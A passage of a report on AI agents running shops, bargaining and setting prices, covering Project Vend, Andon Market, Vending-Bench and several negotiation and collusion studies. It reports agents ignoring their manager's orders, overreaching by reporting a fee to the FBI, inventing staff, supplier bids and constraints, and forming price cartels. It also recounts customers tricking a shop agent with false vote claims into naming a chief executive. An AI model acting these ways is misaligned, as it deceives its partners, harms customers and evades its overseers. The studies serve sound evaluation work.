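Claudius also ran the vote on what to call its new manager. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another convinced Claudius, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had voted for this name. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. According to Anthropic, the people overseeing the project had to take back control. Petersson remembers that the human chief executive resigned the next day. He also told Latent Space that another participant had claimed the support of every Apple employee, which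 gave that participant's suggestion 164,000 votes.

Claudius could have avoided this without special knowledge by accepting one vote from each Slack account and ignoring reports of how other people had voted. But even an honest count could not have made Mihir the chief executive, because the customers had no right to choose one. Claudius treated a message in a customer channel as if it could change who was in charge. A purchasing agent faces the same risk when a supplier writes that the buyer's finance director has already approved a price increase. The agent should check for the approval in the buyer's own records, which the supplier should not be able to edit.

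Many of the Anthropic staff who used the shop enjoyed trying to trick the agent. Ordinary office workers would probably have tried less often, though a supplier with real money at stake might try harder. When Anthropic gave the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, they found it just as easy to exploit. One agent ran the kiosk there and another acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism, they started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

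### Andon Labs' store in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district run by an AI agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease and let Luna decide what kind of shop to open, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Luna also received a $100,000 budget and a corporate credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. An agent with a card can complete a purchase without a person, so Luna was much closer to full autonomy than Claudius was in 2025.

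Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. It stocked board games, tote bags and books about AI. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that it also ordered too many candles. The shop, like Amazon, can correct such a mistake in its next order. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that staff greet customers and restock the shelves.

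Luna also hired the two full-time workers. One of them said in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that the telephone interview went smoothly, but that she found it jarring when Luna revealed only towards the end that it was an AI. However, Andon Labs itself employs the workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). If Luna offered someone $10 an hour, as Claudius did, the offer would therefore not be binding.

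*On Running a Real Business*, an account in Luna's voice after 13 days, reports growing revenue, agreements with local artists and a book club, but also suppliers who stopped replying and cost data that conflicted with the prices the shop wanted to charge. This is the agent's assessment of its own work, and growing revenue doesn't show that a shop can cover its rent and wages. Early sales are also a poor guide because some people come to see an AI run a store. The staff member at the till told Sources that customers most consistently ask Luna for a discount.

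### What newer models do better

Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated vending machine, which lets it compare them under the same conditions. In the first version, Vending-Bench, released in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the human baseline, but every model's results varied widely between runs (systems-analysis.ru's *Vending-Bench and Project Vend*). In one run, Claude decided to close the business, and when the machine's $2 daily fee was still charged to its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as cybercrime.

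The current version is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent running the business for a simulated year, dealing with stock, prices, daily fees, dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. This figure is calculated and is not comparable with the earlier baseline.

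In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is unfair because, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) explains, the model was competing with two others on the same street, and rivals who cut prices leave less profit for everyone. In the single-agent version, Claude Opus 4.7 led in June 2026. Both results predate the strongest models of late 2026.

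Newer models have not always scored higher. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, although it behaved better. According to a post collected by the website Backlist, Anthropic's documentation partly attributes the lower score to Opus 4.8 not holding up well against hostile agents. A company that switches to a newer purchasing model should therefore repeat its tests before keeping the old limits on the model's authority.

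Some of the weaknesses seen in 2025 have lessened. Backlund told Latent Space that earlier models broke down before the end of the simulated year and that current ones always finish it. In the real shop, a newer Claudius is better at avoiding prices that are too low, so it has less need for a strict manager. Seymour now develops new products while Claudius handles daily requests, and a similar division of roles worked for Clothius. The agents can also buy from Amazon themselves.

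That freedom led to a new kind of mistake. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it, but Claudius had already begun the checkout and completed the order before reading the message. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders. Two agents that can spend the same money need software that reserves a purchase for one of them, since a message may arrive too late.

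Models also still invent facts, mostly to satisfy customers in 2025 and to increase profit in 2026. In 2025, when an Andon Labs founder asked who made sure that prices were fair, one agent described a pricing team of four people and made up their names. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. Opus 5 later fabricated supplier bids, and both models coordinated prices with competitors. Fable 5 sometimes reasoned that its customers were only part of a simulation, so it might behave more honestly in a real business, but nobody can rely on that without testing it there.

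A purchasing agent that lies about a competing quote can get a lower price, but it can also lose the supplier's trust. Vending-Bench 2 measures only the first effect because it scores agents on their final balance. Andon Labs found the lies by reading what the agents had written, and a company that judges its purchasing agent by savings would have to do the same to detect them.

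## Language models bargaining with each other

The software that negotiates for Walmart calculates its offers from fixed rules, and a person negotiates for the supplier. Once suppliers have their own agents, language models may bargain on both sides without anyone reading the offers. Two studies from 2026 tested this kind of bargaining. In one, models played a bargaining game for which economists can calculate the best outcome, and in the other, agents traded the belongings of Anthropic's employees.

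### A game with a known best outcome

Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu of the University of Connecticut describe the game in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two levels are equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and if they never agree, both earn nothing.

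Before any cost of delay, their profits are:

- Buyer's profit = $60 × expected sales − payment
- Seller's profit = payment − $30 × quantity

Demand varies around its average, with a standard deviation of 10 units, so the buyer can't count on selling everything. A low-demand buyer who orders 40 units will sell about 36 of them on average, for $2,161. The 40 units cost $1,200 to make, so the deal creates $961 for the two sides to share. This is the *surplus*. No other quantity creates more, because an extra unit is worth its $30 only if it has at least an even chance of selling for $60. With high demand, the best quantity is 80 units and the surplus is $2,161. (That it equals the low-demand buyer's revenue is a coincidence.)

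The payment divides the surplus without changing its size, but delay shrinks it. Each side has a *patience* between 0 and 1, and every round after the first multiplies its profit by that number. If a deal takes three rounds, a buyer with a patience of 0.9 keeps 81% of its profit, and one with a patience of 0.4 keeps 16%.

Liang and Xu compare the models with an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing its own. They took the version in which the seller opens from a 2015 paper by Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, and derived the version in which the buyer opens themselves. If both sides know the demand and the buyer opens, the buyer gets this share of the surplus:

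buyer's share = (1 − seller's patience) ÷ (1 − buyer's patience × seller's patience)

When both sides have a patience of 0.9, the side making the offer should keep 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or 52.6%, of the total gain. With high demand, the buyer should offer $3,423 for 80 units, which leaves it $1,137 and gives the seller $1,023. The seller could refuse and claim the 52.6% for itself in the next round, but its $1,137 would then be worth only 90% as much, or $1,023. It gains nothing by waiting, so it accepts.

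The language models usually needed about three rounds. Suppose that the buyer opens at $3,000, the seller asks for $3,900, and they settle on $3,450. (These offers are invented.)

| | Payment | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, round 1 | $3,423 | $1,137 | $1,023 |
| Haggling, before delay costs | $3,450 | $1,111 | $1,050 |
| Haggling, after delay costs | $3,450 | $900 | $851 |

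The haggling moved the payment by $27 and left both sides worse off than if they had accepted the equilibrium offer at once.

Only the buyer knows its demand, so a high-demand buyer may pretend that its demand is low to get a better price. When both sides' patience is 0.9, the buyer earns more by being honest. Pretending would get it 40 units for $1,655, which it could resell for $2,400, making a profit of $745 compared with $1,137 from honesty. If the buyer's patience is only 0.4, it earns $389 by pretending and $338 by being honest. In equilibrium, a low-demand buyer then orders about 38 units instead of 40, which is just enough to remove the high-demand buyer's gain from pretending.

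### Nearly always a deal, but a slow one

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models. They tested a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The main results come from 2,160 of these negotiations, in which each model bargained against a copy of itself.

The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before delay costs. The flagship models captured 98.9% and the baseline models 91.0%. Most of the missing surplus came from poor terms rather than failed deals. Sellers that made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the best quantities for the two kinds of buyer, although the equilibrium offer would have separated them. High-demand buyers bought 74 units on average, when 80 would have been best.

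The models bargained for 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Delay reduced the surplus by 21% to 34%, depending on how patient the two sides were, compared with an average of less than 4% in equilibrium. The flagship models were slower than the baseline models, so Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before accounting for delay but only 50.8% after.

These losses depend heavily on the assumed cost of waiting. A patience of 0.9 means that each extra round reduces the profit by a tenth. Two language models can exchange offers in seconds, whereas money takes about 16 months to lose a tenth of its value at an interest rate of 8% a year. Liang and Xu therefore treat the delay cost as a stress test. Delay costs would matter to a factory about to run out of parts, or to a company whose agent waits two days for a manager to approve each counteroffer.

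The models responded to the cost of waiting. When Liang and Xu removed that cost from the instructions and the profit calculations, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, while the surplus before delay costs hardly changed. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason before each move shortened negotiations from 2.95 to 2.53 rounds.

### Loss-making contracts and a profit check

Both agents had instructions not to accept a contract that would lose them money. Even so, at least one side made a loss in 19.2% of the baseline models' agreements, compared with 0.6% for the mid-tier models and 0.0% for the flagships.

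Nearly all of these contracts came from two baseline models, GPT-4o-mini, with a rate of 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, with a rate of 20.0%. They were also the only two models that weren't *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before they answer. The third baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, is a reasoning model and had a rate of 2.9%. The two without reasoning are also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements.

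In one case, a low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units when its expected revenue was $2,161, an expected loss of $239. It noted privately that the offer left it a small profit, but even selling all 40 units at $60 each would only have recovered the $2,400. In another case, a seller proposed 45 units for $900 and assured the buyer that this covered its costs, although they were $1,350.

The usual measures of success would not show the buyer's mistake. The two sides reached a deal, and because 40 units was the best quantity, the contract captured 100% of the possible surplus. The seller's $1,200 profit was that $961 surplus plus the buyer's $239 loss.

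A short program outside the model can catch such errors. For the buyer, it calculates the expected revenue from the agreed quantity and blocks any payment above that amount. For the seller, it multiplies the quantity by the unit cost and blocks any payment below the result. The third contract in the table is invented.

| Contract | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units for $2,400 | Buyer may pay at most $2,161 | Blocked |
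| 45 units for $900 | Seller must receive at least $1,350 | Blocked |
| 40 units for $2,150 | Buyer may pay at most $2,161 | Allowed |

The third contract passes because the check only prevents losses, even though the buyer gets just $11 of a $961 surplus. If the company also required a margin of 10% of revenue, the most it could pay for 40 units would fall to $1,945, and the program would block this contract too.

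The check also depends on the forecast. Suppose the company expects demand of 40 units and its agent agrees to pay $2,000 for 40. The program calculates a profit of $161 and allows the contract. If demand averages 30 instead, the company will take in about $1,750 and lose $250.

The program must also read the contract correctly. In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini entered the price per unit where the total payment belonged. If a contract appears to offer 40 units for a total of $45, the seller's check will block it, but the buyer's check will pass it because the price looks low, so a company should also stop deals that look too good.

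Liang and Xu consider instructions alone a sufficient safeguard for the mid-tier and flagship models, and an automatic check essential for weaker ones. Their results are a reason to use the check for all of them. The flagships' 0.0% rate of loss-making agreements comes from 720 agreements, too few to rule out a true rate of about 0.4%. When flagships from different providers bargained with each other, 3 of 1,440 agreements lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. The check also takes very little computation.

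### Who gets the larger share

When each model bargained with itself, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. In a high-demand deal worth $2,161, the buyer would get about $864, $1,080 and $1,513 respectively. Among Alibaba's models, the buyer's share ranged from 53% for the baseline model to 91% for the flagship.

The buyer's share of 91% may mean that Qwen3-Max is a poor seller rather than a good buyer. Liang and Xu also had the three flagships bargain with each other, which helps distinguish between these explanations. The table gives the buyer's share before delay costs.

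| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Both explanations turn out to be right. Qwen3-Max got the largest share from every seller and gave away the most to every buyer.

Liang and Xu instead present Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in these contests, partly because it averaged 67% as a buyer against the other providers' models, while Qwen3-Max averaged 60%. But of these two averages, only Gemini's includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller. When both bought from GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max got 59% and Gemini 54%, though Qwen3-Max took slightly longer, so losses from delay could cancel its lead.

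A company therefore needs to test a model in the role it will play. A supplier that let Qwen3-Max handle all its sales could make the same error in every contract by conceding too much. Each contract could still make a profit and pass the check.

Patience also affected the division. The buyer got 40% of the surplus on average when it was the impatient side, with 0.4 against the seller's 0.9, and 71% when the seller was the impatient side. In equilibrium, these shares would have been about 13% and 91%. The more patient side therefore got the larger share, as it would in equilibrium, but the splits were closer to even.

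According to Liang and Xu, demand, patience, the model's tier and who opened the bargaining together explain only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total.

A company can also write a patience into the prompt that differs from its true patience. When the true patience was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, if the prompt gave the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine did better if the prompt understated it, and GPT-5-mini earned about $234 more when the prompt said 0.7. When the true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers if the prompt overstated it.

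No single setting therefore suits every model and role. In the experiment, both agents were also told how patient each side was. A real supplier's agent would not know the patience value in the buyer's prompt and would have no reason to believe it if told.

### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each agent had a budget of $100. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone, and unlike in Project Vend, no person checked the purchases. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

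Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the versions differed or which one would count until they had answered a survey. The one that counted used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

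The same items were on sale in all four versions, so Anthropic could compare their prices. It estimates that Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought one for $2.45 less. These differences are about 22% and 20% of the median price of $12, or 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. In one example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

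Participants made about five trades each in the real market, so being represented by Haiku in every trade would have cost a person roughly $14. Haiku's users also completed about two fewer deals. Models were assigned at random, which makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between people who chose their own models. But Anthropic notes that the completed sales were not a random sample. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the price gap would come from that rather than from its bargaining, though its users would benefit either way.

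Some mistakes also don't show up in prices. One agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. Anthropic thought this showed an uncanny grasp of his taste, but he didn't need a second one. The agent was working only from a short interview and could not ask him. A profit check could not have caught the mistake, because the price may have been fair.

### A disadvantage that people did not notice

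Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus's individual deals, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The survey also asked people to rank their overall results from the four markets. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split like this would be common even if people had no preference, but 28 people are too few to rule out a preference. Even if 70% of all users would prefer the Opus result, a sample of this size would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time. The disadvantage of having Haiku was evidently hard to notice, but some participants may have noticed it.

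They were also better placed than most companies because they could compare all four results. A purchasing manager usually sees one price from one agent. If the agent pays $15 for something a better agent would have bought for $12, the deal may look fair to everyone involved. For the same reason, when Walmart's suppliers describe an outcome as fair, that doesn't show that either side got good terms.

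*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes simulated consumer purchases in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more. Some agents also exceeded their users' budgets. An authority limit would easily catch the overspending, but a 2% difference on each purchase is hard to catch. Users may not choose the most effective help either. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment in which 243 people used different kinds of AI help to bargain, found that the kind they preferred did not perform best.

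A company could look for such a gap by assigning two models at random to similar purchases and comparing the prices, but it would need many purchases. In one comparison, Anthropic used 44 items that Opus had sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and found an average price gap of $3.64. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a gap a tenth as large would take about 100 times as many, or 4,400. Large companies make that many small purchases, but an individual could not.

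### Does a stronger model get better terms?

In Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices as both buyer and seller. In the bargaining game, Alibaba's flagship was the weakest seller of the three. These results are compatible because Anthropic compared two models from the same provider, and Liang and Xu found the same kind of advantage when they paired two of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. A model's rank failed to predict its share only when the two models came from different providers. The game didn't include Claude, so the two studies can't be compared directly.

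One result from the game seems to contradict even the advantage that more capable models have over weaker ones from the same provider. When Liang and Xu raised the resale price to $120, buyers using GPT-4o-mini earned an average of $2,782, counting failed and loss-making deals, while buyers using GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. They infer that a more capable buyer doesn't always earn more. But each model bargained with itself, so GPT-4o-mini also faced a much weaker seller. A fair comparison would give both buyers the same opponent.

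Imas, Lee and Misra found in *Agentic Interactions* that better models made little difference. They asked people to write instructions for both a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, which would bargain over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned a bonus that rose with their agents' results.

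This task probably left less for the model to do than Project Deal did. The car and the price range were fixed, and the participants had worked out a strategy in advance. In Project Deal, agents had to find trading partners, judge what their owners would like and deal with several bidders at once, so a better model had more opportunities to help. No study has tested this explanation by varying the task while keeping the models the same.

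### Do the instructions matter?

The studies disagree more sharply about the effect of instructions. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to its chance of selling or to the prices it paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1 and could have been due to chance.

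Imas and colleagues found the opposite. The text of the instructions people wrote for their agents accounted for about 63% of the variation in results, and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) also reports that results varied at least as much between agents as between people who bargained for themselves. All the participants had the same goal, so some were better than others at telling an agent how to pursue it. A company that gives every buyer the same model should therefore not expect them all to get the same results.

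The largest test of agents' instructions is a competition that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran in 2025. The published version of the results covers 182,812 negotiations between agents designed by 286 people. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) analysed a slightly smaller set in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. The agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, and another language model scored each agent's instructions for warmth and dominance.

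Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the deals they did reach, they got slightly less for themselves. Dominant agents got more from each deal but failed to agree more often. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every possible deal is worth $100 and that each agent negotiates 100 times. (These figures are invented.)

| | Deals reached | Own share per deal | Total | Total if each failure still earns $20 |
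|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agent | 95 | $45 | $4,275 | $4,375 |
| Dominant agent | 75 | $55 | $4,125 | $4,625 |

The warm agent does better if a failed negotiation earns nothing. But a company can often buy from someone else, and if its second choice is worth $20, the dominant agent does better. The value of warmth therefore depends on what each side can do without the deal. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, who co-wrote the study, says a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it coldly. A small supplier dealing with Walmart may be in that position.

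The competition also doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results. Participants wrote their own instructions, and the warm ones may also have been better in other ways. To find out, Vaccaro and colleagues would have to compare instructions that differ only in tone.

Scale may explain part of the disagreement. Project Deal had 69 participants, so it could have missed an effect that showed up clearly in 180,000 negotiations. The instructions also differed. Anthropic's employees mostly described a manner of speaking in a short interview; one asked for an exasperated cowboy. The participants in the car experiment wrote a whole strategy and tested it. In the bargaining game, the instruction that changed the split was a numerical level of patience known to both sides.

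For a company, this suggests setting the agent's price limits and priorities before worrying about its tone. Language still has some effect. When Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers, the average share for buyers using GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%, while the share for buyers using Gemini-3-Pro fell from 54% to 50%.

### Real suppliers and company safeguards

Liang and Xu left out the safeguards that a company would normally add, such as approval steps, cost databases and rules for referring a case to a person, because they wanted to measure the models' own bargaining. A company that uses those safeguards should see fewer loss-making contracts than they did, but it can't work out how many fewer from their experiment.

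In other respects, the game was easier than real purchasing. The prompt stated the unit cost, the resale price, the likely demand and the formula for profit. A purchasing agent has to find these figures in contracts, quotes and forecasts, and may misread or miss them. The game also had no rival suppliers.

None of these studies involved suppliers that a company would need again the next year. Colleagues in Project Deal had reasons to be pleasant to each other, but they were swapping ping-pong balls and old bikes and didn't rely on each other for regular deliveries. In the other experiments, the agents faced no consequences if the other side later felt cheated.

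That omission matters because the agents were not always candid. Liang and Xu had another language model compare the agents' messages with their private reasoning. In about 56% of turns, an agent appealed to fairness while its private reasoning considered only its own interest, and in about 9% it claimed a constraint that didn't exist. They regard these classifications as exploratory because no person checked them. Appealing to fairness this way is ordinary bargaining, whereas inventing a constraint is lying. Like Vending-Bench 2, the game doesn't measure the harm from lost trust.

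The bargaining game and Project Deal also didn't test how agents handle opponents that deliberately try to trick them. Walsh reports that the agent mentioned earlier, which tried to trick its opponents into revealing private information, was one of the most successful in the competition at claiming value. A flagship model that signs no loss-making contracts with an ordinary opponent might sign some with an opponent that gives it false instructions. The profit check would still work as long as the other side's messages can't change the company's cost figures.

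Liang and Xu recommend limiting the number of bargaining rounds as a safeguard against delay. But the flagship models in their tests took more rounds than the weaker models and captured more of the surplus, so a strict limit could lead to poor agreements or none. They tested only a ten-round limit.

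## Pricing agents and the risk of collusion

When a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's agent, each side has someone pressing for a better deal, but nobody does this for customers when the agents of competing sellers settle on a high price. Customers then pay too much, even though each seller may have a sound reason for its price. If the sellers agree on prices, this is ordinary price-fixing. In *tacit collusion*, they never agree, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to a cut by lowering their own prices.

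### Why neither seller cuts its price

Suppose two sellers compete for the same customers. In this invented example, each earns 50 per period while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 80 for one period. The rival then cuts its price too, and each earns 20 in every later period.

Whether undercutting pays depends on the seller's patience, *d*. As in the bargaining game, 1 earned in the next period is worth *d* today. Keeping the price high is worth 50 + 50*d* + 50*d*² and so on, which adds up to 50 ÷ (1 − *d*). Undercutting is worth 80 + 20*d* ÷ (1 − *d*). High prices last if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

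- 50 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 80 + 20*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)
- 50 ≥ 80 × (1 − *d*) + 20*d*
- 50 ≥ 80 − 60*d*
- *d* ≥ 0.5

A seller therefore keeps its price high if it values the next period's profit at least half as much as today's. Nearly every company meets this condition. At an interest rate of 8%, profit a year from now is worth 93% of profit today, and for the many sellers that change their prices daily, the next period is only a day away.

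Sellers' impatience is thus a weak protection for customers. Customers are better protected if sellers can't find a common high price without discussing it, or can't tell when a rival has cut its price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to sellers that notice only some of their rivals' cuts. In the example, if a seller notices a cut with probability *r*, the threshold becomes 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). It is 0.5 if sellers notice every cut, 0.67 if they notice half and 0.91 if they notice one in ten, so better information about competitors makes high prices easier to maintain.

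### Two sellers run by GPT-4

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high without being told to. In the first version of the study, two GPT-4 agents sold similar products that each cost $1 to make. They set prices at the same time in each of 300 periods. Each agent was given both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could not send each other messages, and neither was told that its rival was a computer.

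Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. In one, they added only that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the other, they invited risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units.

If each seller had chosen its best price for a single period, given the other's price, both would have charged $1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both would have charged $1.92. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the agents averaged $1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between those prices. With the other prompt, they charged more, sometimes above $1.92, and earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have.

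To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. The price rose by about 4 cents on average, and fell by about the same amount when the sentence was about undercutting instead.

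This is good evidence that fear of a price war raised prices, but 4 cents is a small part of the gap between $1.47 and $1.69. The agents also retaliated only mildly. Even with the prompt that led to higher prices, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next period. A seller that had recognized this would probably have undercut its rival.

### Newer models and mixed markets

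GPT-4's successors behave similarly. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that didn't mention undercutting, the average price was $1.79. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the prompt that didn't mention undercutting, about three quarters of the runs ended above the competitive price, but only 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

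In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in one market and varied which models they used. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. The middle column shows the share of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing that the sellers captured.

| Models in the market | Extra profit captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | $1.91 |
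| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | $1.51 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | –15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

A company can't tell from its own model alone whether the market will stay competitive. Mixing all four models nearly eliminated the extra profit, while mixing Gemini and Claude increased it. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices and kept prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less.

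The GPT-5 nano sellers charged the highest prices but earned less than they would have under competition, because their prices had drifted so high that many customers stopped buying. Sellers also earned less than they would have under competition in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, where they kept their opening price of $3.00 and made less than half the competitive profit.

These results suggest that fear of retaliation doesn't explain all the high prices. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. Prices may have stayed high partly because the agents had stopped experimenting. Customers pay the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. If agents have stopped experimenting, making one keep testing lower prices could solve the problem, and its owner might profit if a lower price turned out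 to earn more. This would help less if the agents had correctly concluded that a cut would start a price war. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, which may have made the agents more likely to stop experimenting.

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers in tests with a DeepSeek reasoning model. Prices averaged $1.80 with two sellers, $2.00 with three and $1.63 with four. With five, prices never settled, and the lowest price at the end averaged $1.51. They conclude that collusion fails with five sellers because $1.51 is only 3% above $1.47, but $1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price for five is about $1.31, so customers were still paying about 15% too much, and the added competition helped less than the study suggests.

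Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which margins at two stations competing locally rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. No comparable study exists for language models, although Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing.

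### Vending machines that made agreements

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-seller version of Andon Labs' vending test, the agents can also email, trade with and pay each other. Each runs a vending machine at the same location. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each is told to maximise its money balance over time.

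In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, according to Futurism. Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did.

Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages, so it had more opportunities to collude.

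In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also fabricated supplier bids and paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six runs. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. TechRepublic reports that it later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between the sellers anyway.

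Accounts of the result differ. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, and attributes Opus 5's $11,182 to the single-seller test. If that is right, the comparison with a strong human strategy was fairer than it seemed.

Customers can benefit when an agent breaks a truce, because the price usually falls. But the truces were the kind of agreement that competition law has always prohibited, and the agents' emails recorded them. Fish and colleagues' agents made no agreement, so they left no such evidence.

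### RealPage and shared rent data

Competitors can also coordinate through a company that serves all of them. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords every day. The US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and helped them keep rents high.

RealPage settled in November 2025 and accepted a monitor for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). Its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists further terms:

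- RealPage may train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate the effect of location for any area smaller than a state.
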